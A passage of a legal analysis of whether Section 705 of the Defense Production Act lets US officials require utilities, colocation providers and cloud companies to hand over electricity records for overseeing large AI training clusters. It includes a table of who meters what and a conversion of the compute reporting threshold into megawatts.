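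Past surveys show how BIS interprets its power, but they don't establish that a court would agree. Companies may have answered to avoid the expense of a lawsuit. Still, after the dispute over the network survey had made the news, Congress extended the Act in 2018 and again in 2025 and kept Section 705 in force. The government could cite those extensions as a sign that Congress accepted such surveys.

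### Energy in the definition of national defense

The government could also argue, without mentioning AI, that it needs the records to manage energy supply. The Act's definition of national defense includes "energy production or construction," so an energy program can qualify without any link to the military.

A data center, however, mostly consumes energy, and many utilities deliver power that other companies generate. To cover them, the government would have to rely on the phrase "any directly related activity". That reading is plausible, because sensible planning of new power plants requires knowing how much electricity customers will use. Levin (2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst, notes in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony to a House subcommittee, that Executive Order 13603 includes energy "distribution and use" when it assigns the power to decide which programs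 qualify for Title I. A president can't widen a statute by executive order, but the wording shows that the executive branch has taken the broader view since 2012.

The government could also argue that it needs the data to protect critical infrastructure, an argument that is strongest in an emergency. After the hurricanes of 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used Title I to speed up contracts for building housing and restoring electrical systems. It issued 515 priority orders and contracts between late August and the end of November. An official deciding which repairs should come first could reasonably ask a utility how much load each damaged line normally carried. Routine collection of one data center's readings would be much harder to defend as protection of the grid.

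Section 106 designates energy a strategic and critical material, which at most confirms that Congress saw energy supply as within the DPA's scope. The designation doesn't create a power to collect records, though the section's ban on new allocation and pricing powers doesn't block a demand for them.

The Act's definition of "facilities" may be more useful for reaching colocation providers than anything it says about energy. Facilities include nearly all buildings other than farms, places of worship and private homes, along with "services relating to the use of" a building, which is close to what a colocation provider sells. Since the President can allocate facilities under Title I, the government could argue that it needed to know how much data-center space and power existed before deciding whether to allocate any. That argument would be more convincing if officials were considering an allocation.

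### The April 2026 determinations

On 20 April 2026, President Trump issued five determinations under Section 303, the part of Title III that covers purchases and other support for production. Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026) lists their subjects as coal and baseload power, large-scale energy infrastructure, grid equipment, petroleum, and natural gas. *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026), a post on the local blog Sheridan Express, says the determinations include data centers. If they do, a request for data centers' electricity records would look like ordinary administration of a DPA program.

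The official text doesn't support the blog. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), on large-scale energy infrastructure, covers the development, manufacturing and deployment of "energy and energy-related infrastructure". It lists engineering, site acquisition and preparation, permitting, early-stage financing, manufacturing capacity and "enabling infrastructure", and never mentions data centers. In context, "enabling infrastructure" most naturally means things that make energy projects possible, such as access roads or grid connections, not customers who use the power, though someone might argue that it includes data centers.

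The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) covers grid equipment, including transformers, transmission lines, substations and circuit breakers. It doesn't mention data centers either. In the White House's determination on coal, *Presidential Determination No. 2026-08* (2026), Trump wrote that without enough coal power the country would lack the stable electricity needed for defense installations, industrial growth and technologies with high energy demands, such as AI. AI's demand for power is therefore one of his stated reasons for supporting coal plants, but he did not authorize the Energy Department to support data centers.

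That reason still helps the government, because if officials are spending DPA money partly to meet AI's need for more electricity, they can argue that they should know how much electricity AI uses and where. The Standing's *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to direct ~$700M to the coal industry* (2026), an entry in an online tracker of government actions, reported that about $425 million in DPA funds would go to 13 existing coal plants in ten states. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced plans for up to $150 million more for petroleum production, storage and logistics at refineries.

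To choose among coal plants or transformer projects, the department would want to know which regions were short of power and how fast demand was growing. A utility's total load, its forecasts and the combined demand of its data-center customers would all help, but one tenant's readings would rarely affect the choice. The determinations therefore support requiring regional or grouped figures much better than they support requiring the records an overseer would need to estimate activity at a particular cluster.

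Trump also made the data less necessary by waiving the usual conditions for Title III support. Akin Gump says the waiver removes the need for findings on individual awards and for the related market and cost analyses. A utility could ask why the department needs its load data for analyses that are no longer required. The department could respond that it still needs a basis for choosing projects, and that a different section of the Act, which the waiver does not cover, requires it to justify each Title III action to Congress within 30 days.

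Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* points out that the determinations don't directly require companies to do anything, so none of them orders anyone to hand over information. The department could get data by contract from companies that accept Title III money, because they usually agree to reporting and audits. It would need Section 705 or some other power only for companies that had taken no money, which probably include most colocation providers.

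### Who has defended a broad reading

BIS is the most important defender of a broad reading of Section 705. In 2024 it argued that the section covered companies that merely had the hardware to develop advanced models, but it did not extend that argument to the companies that house the hardware or supply its power.

Legal writing on the DPA and AI has concentrated on Title I, particularly since February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Biden's 2023 AI order makes it harder for a company to claim that the Act doesn't reach AI at all, but doesn't make every demand lawful. The order is an even weaker precedent for demanding data from a utility. It supports using the Act to ask about AI, but its reporting duties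 applied to developers and cluster owners, not to their suppliers.

Rozenshtein also cites James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. According to Baker, FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have read the Act as letting the government make companies accept contracts for products they don't normally supply. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant this power clearly, and that it didn't. Rozenshtein adds that the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find vast powers in vague laws, supports the same conclusion.

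Baker's objection has less force against a demand for records, because Congress clearly authorized such demands. But Congress left unclear how closely the records must relate to work under the DPA, and neither the agencies' broad view of Title I nor Baker's criticism of it resolves that question.

Baker also observes that the government can sometimes get what it wants through consultation just because a legal power might be available. A utility that received a letter citing Section 705 might well share monthly totals rather than risk prosecution over a doubtful point of law, and no court would then decide whether the government was entitled to the data.

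## The case that Section 705 cannot be used this way

A utility fighting a Section 705 demand could borrow many of its arguments from critics of Biden's 2023 AI order. In congressional hearings, policy papers and comments on the 2024 proposed rule, they argued that the DPA did not let him make AI companies report to the government. Their arguments concerned AI developers and sometimes cluster owners. None of these critics seems to have discussed electric utilities, so applying their reasoning to a utility is an inference.

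The strongest version of the critics' argument starts from the DPA's purpose, which is to secure the goods and services the country's defense needs. Section 705 lets the President question anyone, but only to help carry out the Act. On this view, monitoring private AI companies in case their models turn out to be dangerous falls outside that purpose, and Congress would have to pass a new law to authorize it.

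### Whether the Act reaches AI at all

Critics often combined this argument with a much broader one, that the DPA does not cover AI at all. The two should be considered separately, because a utility could win on the narrower argument even if it lost on the broader one.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* came close to making the broad claim, objecting that nobody had yet proved AI vital to the national defense. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired a March 2024 hearing published as the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), also came close. She asked what the reporting duties had to do with defense production and called this use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal".

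The claim that AI is beyond the Act was weak in 2024 and is weaker now. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, notes that BIS had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994. Even the order's most thorough critic, Mehra (2025), accepts in *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center brief, that a president could use the DPA to fund AI for the battlefield or protect the supply of AI chips for defense.

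Hegseth's threat against Anthropic also makes it awkward for the executive branch to deny that the Act covers AI. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and on 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to back down. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, which he called an enormous escalation from the information-gathering power in Title VII that Biden had used. On this view, demanding reports is far more modest than ordering a company to supply a product. But the lawyers were arguing about compelled contracts and discussed Section 705 mostly for contrast.

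### Supply and oversight

The narrower claim is that the DPA covers AI but doesn't authorize general monitoring of it. Chilson (2024), head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology advocacy group, made this case in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, written testimony for Mace's hearing. Biden's order cited the DPA without naming a section, so Chilson inferred that it must have relied on Section 705. Chilson noted that officials mostly use Section 705 surveys to decide where to spend Title III money on expanding production, whereas Biden's order would not expand AI production and might discourage it. Chilson added that Biden had not identified any risk that American industry would be unable to supply the AI needed for defense.

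Twenty state attorneys general made a similar point in a letter to Raimondo. According to a press release from the Utah Attorney General, who led the group, they argued that the Act lets the President order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology.

This description fits Title I but is too narrow for the whole Act, because it leaves out the industry studies in Section 705, which don't depend on any later order or purchase. Requiring officials to find a shortage before studying an industry would make little sense, because one reason to do a study is to learn whether a shortage exists.

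Some critics also seem not to have known how often the government uses this power. At the hearing, Representative Tim Burchett asked whether anyone had used the DPA to get information from companies rather than to encourage production. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, knew of no case, and Chilson knew of none before the AI order. Yet BIS had been running mandatory surveys for decades, and Chilson's own written testimony mentioned them. *Mission Critical* (Nicastro 2024), testimony to another House subcommittee nine days earlier, had described such surveys as the best-known use of Section 705.

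Mehra's version of the argument is harder to answer. Mehra accepts that the President has wide discretion to collect information, but only for "the enforcement or administration" of the Act, which Mehra takes to mean securing goods and services for the national defense. Mehra thinks the reports Biden required would mainly have helped officials design future AI regulation. BIS gave this view some support in a passage Bullock quotes. It wrote that it wanted up-to-date information for "making policy decisions" about AI and the national defense, and making AI policy is much broader than administering the DPA.

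To test whether a demand is close enough to the Act's purposes, Mehra borrows from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The case concerned an order President Clinton issued under the Procurement Act, which, like Section 705, gives the President wide discretion. Mehra reads the decision as requiring a clear "nexus", or connection, between a president's order and the purposes of the statute it relies on.

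*Reich* is weaker support than Mehra suggests. Clinton's order penalized federal contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, and the court struck it down because it conflicted with federal labor law, without holding that it was too remote from government purchasing. The nexus test comes from a 1979 case, *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, in which the same court upheld President Carter's use of federal contracts to hold down wages and prices. If the connection between that policy and government purchasing was close enough, a judge might accept a fairly loose connection under the DPA.

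Bullock replies that the critics have a reasonable case against the policy but a poor one against its legality. Under the Act's broad definition of national defense, presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes well beyond weapons, such as getting natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and blocking Chinese acquisitions of American chip companies. Bullock also quotes a 2021 paper by Baker, the former military appeals judge. Baker predicted that using Section 705 to question AI companies would cause controversy, but he considered the section clearly written and the authority strong.

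This reply answers the claim that the Act covers only weapons, but it doesn't fully answer Mehra. In the gas and chip cases, presidents used other DPA powers that Congress had described in detail. Those cases provide little evidence of how far the information power extends when officials use it alone. To use it that way, the government needs to rely on the clause on industrial base studies and conduct a genuine study.

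The Act's history doesn't settle the matter for either side. Mehra argues that presidents have traditionally used the Act for tangible shortages, and that the original definition of national defense covered only military and atomic energy operations. But the 1950 text, which Nicastro quotes, also covered any agency "directly or indirectly concerned with the national defense". Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, complains that both parties have turned a wartime law into a general-purpose economic tool under an "ever-expanding definition". That may be a fair complaint about policy, but Congress did much of the expanding itself, with amendments in 1994, 2003 and 2009, which makes it harder to argue that the law is still narrow.

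### Emergencies and open-ended reporting

Many critics called the DPA an emergency law and said there was no AI emergency. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, made this argument when it asked BIS to withdraw the proposed rule. Mace said that the country wasn't at war and that any AI emergency would not be temporary, so the President's new powers had no logical end.

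Section 705 does not require an emergency. Even the DPA's stronger Title I powers are used daily in peacetime. The Defense Department places about 300,000 priority orders a year, according to Nicastro. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would let the President use those powers only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that this could narrow current law, which implies that the law doesn't already require an emergency. A later bill is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant, but here it is consistent with the text.

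The critics have a stronger objection to reports that never end. Bullock acknowledges that past surveys were mostly one-off efforts that led to a single assessment, and that the quarterly rule would have been new. Even ordinary surveys made President George H. W. Bush uneasy. After signing an extension of the Act in 1992, he said that using Section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. Bullock answers that nothing in the Act forbids a continuing study. That seems right, though "study" more naturally suggests something with an end. The objection to endless reporting would be weak if a utility were asked only for monthly totals from one past year.

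### One more step to the utility

According to Mehra, a lawful order on AI would have to show three things: a concrete connection to national defense capabilities, a specific and identifiable threat, and measures tied to tangible defense needs. Congress didn't write these into the Act as separate tests, and a requirement for an identifiable threat is hard to find in Section 705. They still help show how extending an order from AI companies to utilities affects the argument.

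Suppose BIS is studying whether power shortages would limit the computing available to the military, and it asks a utility how much power it has committed to data centers in one region and how much those data centers draw at peak. The connection between the utility and the military is indirect, but every step in it concerns supply. A judge who accepted that the military would need advanced AI models could follow the reasoning without much trouble.

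If BIS instead asked the same utility for fifteen-minute readings from every customer above 50 megawatts, hoping to spot large undisclosed training runs, it would be using one company's records to investigate another. The utility's capacity to supply anything would be irrelevant. Critics who thought it improper to question AI developers for this purpose would find it worse to question their electricity suppliers.

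The revocation of the 2023 AI order weakened the government's position here. Section 705 also covers information needed to enforce regulations and orders issued under the Act. While Biden's order was in effect, BIS could have argued with some force that meter readings would help it catch cluster owners who failed to report. Now that the order is gone, and because the proposed rule was never made final, there is no known DPA duty to disclose a large cluster that BIS could use the readings to enforce.

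Chilson's complaint that the AI order had "no limiting principle" also has more force here. If BIS can question a utility because AI needs electricity, it can also question the company that supplies cooling water, and perhaps the bank that financed the building. The government's best response is that a supply study allows BIS to question only respondents whose answers would change its estimate of what the industry can produce. That limit is loose, and it disappears if officials are looking for hidden activity instead of measuring capacity.

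Utilities, though, can't as easily use an argument central to the case against the AI order, that there was no shortage. Chilson pointed to how fast AI was advancing, and Mehra to more than $214 billion in AI revenues in the year or so after Biden signed the order. The argument is harder to make about electricity because Trump's April 2026 determinations treat energy supply as a defense problem. Even while condemning the AI order, the National Taxpayers Union granted that energy security was "definitely related to national security", and Mehra counts securing energy for essential defense efforts as part of the Act's plain meaning.

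Utilities may also be more willing to sue than the companies and trade groups closest to the 2024 rule, which mostly asked BIS to soften it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports instead of quarterly ones. CCIA, a technology trade association, asked for annual or semi-annual reports in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024). SIIA, a software industry group, acknowledged BIS's role under the DPA in its *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55* (2024) but warned that quarterly reports would be a heavy burden. Anthropic asked for semi-annual reports, according to Bullock, and OpenAI wanted limits on how BIS could use the answers.

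Bullock took these comments as a sign that nobody with the right to sue was likely to do so. That prediction doesn't apply to utilities. Leading AI companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, but utilities have made no such promise. A utility would also be handing over facts about its customers, some of whom might press it to resist.

### The major questions doctrine

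Mehra also argues that the AI order might have violated the major questions doctrine, which requires more than a plausible reading of a statute to support a power of vast economic or political significance.

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had used a section of the Clean Air Act that let it set emission limits based on the "best system of emission reduction" to shift electricity generation from coal toward gas, wind and solar. By the agency's own modelling, the plan would have cost billions of dollars, closed dozens of coal plants and eliminated tens of thousands of jobs. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress hadn't clearly granted this power. The majority noted that the agency had relied on a rarely used provision of an old law, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar program itself.

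There are some parallels. Section 705 is also old, and officials had not used it for standing quarterly reports on a technology. Congress was considering AI bills when Biden signed the order, and Mehra cites the 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024 as a sign of political significance. Mehra thinks the costs of compliance and delay could also be significant, but gives no dollar figures.

A reporting duty costs far less than the regulation at issue in *West Virginia*. BIS estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year. Even at $500 an hour, that is $2.5 million, roughly a thousandth of the low end of "billions". A single request for a utility's monthly totals would probably cost far less, and answering it wouldn't change which customers the utility serves, what it charges them or how it generates power.

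Critics have a stronger objection to the breadth of the power the government would be claiming than to the burden of one form. At the 2024 hearing, Mace asked whether the same justification could support demands for sensitive plans from firms in any emerging technology. Thierer and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said yes, and Chilson expected people to "continue to walk down this road". A judge might well be reluctant to accept that Section 705 lets officials collect anything useful to national security, from anyone, for as long as they like, but the government can avoid this problem by claiming a narrower power.

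Defending the AI order at the hearing, Representative Gerald Connolly argued that congressional inaction creates a vacuum that almost demands action from the other branches. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, who also defended the order, likewise attributed the use of the DPA to the absence of legislation. Neither relied on the text of Section 705, which was the better argument. Congressional inaction gives a president no new authority, and in *West Virginia* it counted against the government. In *Youngstown* (1952), which Mehra cites, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution, even during the Korean War.

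The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, is more recent but only a little more useful to a utility. Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency but doesn't mention tariffs. The Court held, six to three, that the law did not authorize the tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine, though Rozenshtein describes the ruling as a use of it. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

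Mehra noted in 2025 that courts had traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, and thought they might extend it to executive orders. In the ruling, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett were willing to apply it to a president's own action under an emergency law, so the government couldn't assume a demand was exempt just because it came from the White House.

But Trump lost the tariff case because Congress hadn't named the power he claimed. Section 705 does name the power to obtain information and require reports, though it leaves unclear how far "enforcement or administration" of the Act extends. A utility seems better off contesting those words through ordinary statutory interpretation, as Justice Kagan and the justices who joined her did with the tariff law, because it then doesn't have to persuade a judge that a request for meter data is a matter of vast national significance.

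### How much weight a court would give BIS

Until 2024, BIS would have had an advantage in such an argument. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dated from 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in June 2024, less than three months before BIS published its proposed rule, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

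This matters most where the scope of Section 705 is unclear. A judge would decide whether a search for undisclosed clusters counts as administering the DPA, and whether a study of the "United States industrial base" can cover the electricity use of a utility's customers. BIS could offer its view, but the judge wouldn't have to adopt it merely because it was reasonable.

Within those limits, the government still has considerable discretion. The Court recognized in *Loper Bright* that Congress sometimes deliberately gives an agency discretion, and cited "appropriate" as the kind of word that does so. A judge then sets the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them. Section 705's phrase "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" is about as plain a grant of discretion as Congress writes. A judge who agreed that a study of power supply served the Act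 would probably let BIS decide whether it needed monthly or weekly figures.

Judges can still give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted early and has held consistently. BIS has surveyed industries' suppliers for decades, but its view that Section 705 supports standing reports on AI clusters dates only from 2024 and rested partly on the now-revoked AI order. BIS has no known position on using Section 705 to obtain the records of a utility's customers.

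Courts might defer more to a president who cites a foreign threat. Mehra expects this, pointing to *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on entry to the United States and was reluctant to second-guess the President on national security. That deference could help if officials suspected that a foreign government was secretly renting a cluster in an American data center. It would help much less with a routine request for the electricity load of every large data center a utility serves.

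## Which records operators and utilities hold, and whether each can be asked

An AI developer, a cloud company, a colocation provider, a utility and an on-site power supplier may all keep records of the electricity that one cluster uses. They measure it at different points, so a demand for records written for one may be useless if sent to another. An on-site power supplier runs generators at the data center, such as gas turbines or fuel cells, and sells their output to the operator.

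The table describes typical arrangements, but contracts vary and one company can fill several roles. For example, a cloud company may own its buildings, or a developer may build its own power plant.

| Respondent | What it measures | Usual interval | Can it tell one tenant from another? | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Its own computing jobs and chip use, and electricity if it runs the servers | Seconds or minutes | It sees only its own work | On rented machines, the building's total load and cooling |
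| Cloud company | Power drawn by its servers, and the chips each customer rents | Seconds or minutes | Yes, by customer account | Usually, what a customer's job is computing |
| Colocation provider | Power to each tenant's racks or rooms, supply to the building, and cooling | Minutes, with monthly bills | Yes, if each tenant has its own meter | The number and type of chips, and the tenant's own customers |
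| Utility | Energy and peak demand at the site's grid connection | 15 minutes to an hour, with monthly bills | Usually not within one building | Power generated on site, and how the load divides between computers and cooling |
| On-site power supplier | Output of its generators and the fuel they burn | Seconds to an hour, with monthly bills | Usually not | Power the site takes from the grid |

Cloud companies have the most useful records for overseeing AI because they can match electricity use to particular chips and customers. Colocation providers can usually match it to a tenant but not to chips.

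A utility's readings can be misleading on their own. If a data center uses 150 megawatts and gets 100 of them from turbines on the site, the utility's meter shows 50. An official would also need the turbine company's records to get the total. The utility also can't distinguish a building with one 120-megawatt tenant from a building with thirty tenants using 4 megawatts each. Large training runs can make a site's load swing within seconds as thousands of chips start and stop together, but a fifteen-minute average doesn't show those swings.

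Some colocation providers charge a flat fee for reserved power, so they may not have accurate readings for each tenant. Section 705 lets the President require a company to keep records but doesn't mention requiring it to buy equipment, so a provider could agree to record readings from its existing meters but refuse to rewire the building.

Officials can address a Section 705 demand to any of the five, because the Act counts every kind of private company as a "person". The harder questions are whether a reporting duty written for clusters applies to a company that only houses them, and whether a utility's promises to its customers hinder such a demand.

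### Whether a colocation provider "possesses" a cluster

The 2023 AI order applied to anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large-scale computing cluster. The proposed rule defined such a cluster as computing hardware that meets the thresholds, so the quoted terms apply to the hardware, not the building that houses it.

A colocation provider acquires land, transformers and chillers, while its tenant acquires the chips. The word "develop" helps the government only slightly more than "acquire", because the order was about developing a cluster, and property companies use the word for developing a data center. A provider that designed a tenant's network and installed its racks might count as developing a cluster, but one that supplied an empty hall with power and cooling would not.

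"Possess" is the hardest term to apply to a colocation provider. In law, possessing a thing usually means physically controlling it and intending to do so. A landlord doesn't possess the furniture in a tenant's apartment, but a warehouse does possess the goods its customers leave there, even though it doesn't own them. A colocation provider resembles the landlord if the tenant leases a locked hall, holds the keys and sends its own staff to maintain the machines. It is more like the warehouse if it controls who enters, replaces failed parts and restarts servers on request.

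Even in the second arrangement, the provider acts on the tenant's instructions and usually can't log in to the machines, so most colocation providers would have a good argument that they possessed nothing reportable. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) described the proposal as covering "AI developers and hardware providers". That phrase is a law firm's shorthand, but it is consistent with this reading, because an ordinary colocation provider supplies no computing hardware.

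Some contracts let a provider seize a tenant's equipment if the tenant stops paying. A provider that seized a large cluster would have "come into possession" of it, even under the proposed rule's narrower wording. A provider that rents out its own chips is a cloud company for those chips.

BIS could close the gap by imposing a duty on anyone who owns, operates or houses a cluster, or supplies it with power. Section 705 doesn't require respondents to possess what officials ask about, so this wording would cover colocation providers, provided the demand for information served one of the Act's purposes. Section 709 would require BIS to publish the regulation, normally allow at least 30 days for comment, and respond to the comments in writing.

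Even with new wording, a provider that doesn't know which chips are in its tenant's racks couldn't say whether they exceed 10^20 operations per second. BIS may once have meant to deal with this problem. Its proposed rule borrowed a definition of "knowledge" from the export-control regulations that includes being aware that something is highly probable, but BIS never used the term in the reporting duty. Limiting the rule to providers who know they house a large cluster would be fairer to them, but it would also give them a reason not to ask what their tenants have installed.

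BIS could avoid the dispute over who possesses the cluster by sending providers a one-time survey about the power they deliver to each tenant, since providers possess their own meter records. If BIS wanted a standing reporting duty, it could set the trigger in megawatts, which a provider can measure.

### Converting computing power into megawatts

The conversion starts by dividing 10^20 by the number of operations one chip can perform each second, which gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the rest of the server, and then by an allowance for cooling and electrical losses gives the total power.

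Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster needs roughly 101,000 of these chips to reach the threshold. At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw 71 megawatts. Their servers also power processors, memory, network cards and fans. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip, which brings the total to 129 megawatts. If the building uses another 20 percent for cooling and losses, the site needs about 155 megawatts.

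Nvidia's B200 is from the generation after the H100 and is in wide use in 2026. It is faster and draws more power, up to about 1 kilowatt per chip and up to 14.3 kilowatts per eight-chip server. The table uses the same 20 percent allowance throughout.

| Chip and arithmetic | Operations per second, per chip | Chips needed | Chips alone | With servers | With cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
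| H100, 16-bit | 0.989 × 10^15 | 101,000 | 71 MW | 129 MW | 155 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.979 × 10^15 | 50,500 | 35 MW | 64 MW | 77 MW |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | 44,400 | 44 MW | 79 MW | 95 MW |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 22,200 | 22 MW | 40 MW | 48 MW |
| B200, 4-bit | 9 × 10^15 | 11,100 | 11 MW | 20 MW | 24 MW |

One computing threshold can therefore correspond to between 24 and 155 megawatts. Much of that spread comes from numeric precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the operations these chips do per second, so about half as many chips are needed to reach the threshold.

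BIS didn't say which precision to use. The proposed rule counted "integer or floating-point operations" and used the cluster's theoretical maximum "for AI training". "Maximum" suggests the fastest arithmetic the chip offers, but "for AI training" suggests the formats developers actually train with, which have been moving from 16-bit toward 8-bit and, more recently, 4-bit. Two companies with B200 clusters could read the rule differently, and one could own four times as many chips as the other before it had to report. Akin Gump restated the threshold as 100 exaflops, which covers only floating-point operations and doesn't specify the precision either.

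BIS did settle a smaller ambiguity about how to count operations. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The proposed rule counted that as two operations, following the industry convention that Nvidia also uses for its published speeds. A company that counted each such step as one operation would have reported half its true speed.

The cooling allowance affects the estimate less than numerical precision does. For the H100 cluster at 16 bits, an efficient building that adds 10 percent for cooling would need 142 megawatts, and an inefficient one that adds 50 percent would need 193. Metered power would usually be lower than any of these figures, because servers seldom run at their maximum rating for long.

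The calculation also works in reverse, from power to computing speed. If a utility reports that a site draws 100 megawatts, and officials assume that all of it goes to AI servers and their cooling, the site would have about 65,000 H100s or about 47,000 B200s. The H100s would fall short of the threshold at 16-bit precision but exceed it at 8-bit. The B200s would just exceed it at 16-bit and reach more than four times the threshold at 4-bit. The same power reading is consistent with speeds from 0.65 × 10^20 to 4.2 × 10^20 operations per second.

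This makes it hard to choose a megawatt trigger. A trigger of 100 megawatts, the figure Trump used to define data center projects for faster permits, would miss a cluster of B200s that just met the computing threshold, whichever of the three precisions was used. A trigger of 24 megawatts would catch it, but would also catch many sites that train no AI, such as ordinary cloud data centers, video storage, bitcoin mines and, if the rule applied to every customer of a utility, steelworks and chemical plants. A multi-tenant building could also exceed the trigger without containing a large cluster.

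The computing threshold is also too broad, because it measures what a cluster could do. A cluster that only runs finished models to answer users' questions would meet the threshold without doing any training. But it has AI chips that its owner could switch to training, unlike a bitcoin mine, whose chips can perform only one kind of calculation.

BIS could reasonably use megawatts as a first filter, asking operators above a certain load what kind of computing they do and then asking only some of them for more. A bitcoin mine's answer would be relevant to a study of how much power is available for computing, because its grid connection could one day serve an AI cluster. But if BIS were searching for undeclared training runs, it would be demanding records from companies, such as bitcoin miners, that had nothing to do with the subject.

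### Which utilities are "persons"

Investor-owned utilities, electric cooperatives and city power departments are all "persons" under the Act. State power authorities are too, because the Act's definition includes "any State or local government or agency thereof". Public power districts, which supply much of Nebraska, are local government bodies and should be covered by the same language.

A municipal utility might object on constitutional grounds. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order local officials to carry out a federal program, but it left open whether Congress can require them just to provide information. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it added that the ban doesn't apply when Congress regulates an activity that states and private companies both engage in, and treats them alike. Selling electricity is such an activity. The objection would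 probably fail if BIS sent the same questions to city-owned and investor-owned utilities, but it would be more serious if only city-owned utilities received them.

It is doubtful whether the Act can be used to request records from federal utilities. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and the Bonneville Power Administration are arms of the United States government, which the Act's current definition of "person" doesn't mention. The original 1950 definition expressly included "the United States or any agency thereof" and exempted governments at every level from the Act's punishments. Congress replaced the old definitions in 1992, according to the U.S. Code's notes, and the later definition contains neither the reference to the United States nor the exemption. That later wording was in place by the end of 2023. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950),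 a running compilation of the statute, lists a further amending law of 2 September 2026.

The omission suggests that federal agencies are no longer covered, and courts generally presume that "person" in a statute doesn't include the federal government. But the definition begins with "includes", so the list may not be complete, and the TVA, as a corporation, may be covered anyway. The survey regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the eCFR, define "person" to include the government of the United States. When BIS issued them in 2015, it wrote that it collected survey data from both government and private sources. However, BIS can't add a respondent that Congress left out, and judges no longer have to defer to its reading of the statute.

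I don't expect anyone to litigate the point. The President can direct Bonneville, which is part of the Energy Department, to share its records, and he appoints the TVA's board. Prosecuting either under Section 705 would require one part of the federal government to prosecute another.

Both also sell much of their power wholesale to local utilities. The city utility or cooperative that bills a data center on a local network would hold its meter records, and the definition covers both types of utility. Congress also left the old exemption from punishment out of the current definition, so a city utility that willfully refuses to answer can't rely on that exemption.

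### Tenant contracts and state customer-data rules

Golden Valley Electric Association, a cooperative that served about 44,000 meters around Fairbanks, Alaska, tried to keep electricity records from the federal government by citing its customers' privacy. In 2010 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), looking for people growing marijuana under lamps, subpoenaed some 14 months of electricity use at three homes, along with the customers' names and payment details. The cooperative refused, mainly because its policy was to keep members' records confidential.

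The cooperative lost. In *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (Fletcher, 2012), a federal appeals court held that the readings were the cooperative's own business records, so customers ordinarily had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. The government didn't need a search warrant or probable cause. The records only had to be relevant to the investigation, a requirement the court called "not especially constraining".

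The case involved a different statute, which lets officials demand records for drug investigations, but it shows that a utility's customer records have no general immunity from a federal demand. The reasoning also fits the readings that a colocation provider takes with its own meters and keeps to run its business.

Fletcher left respondents one possible ground for resisting a subpoena, writing that a company's guarantee to protect its customers' records "might suffice," depending on the circumstances and the type of information. Golden Valley had shown only an internal policy, not an agreement with its customers. A colocation provider would often have such an agreement, because large tenants commonly insist on confidentiality clauses and treat their power use as commercially sensitive.

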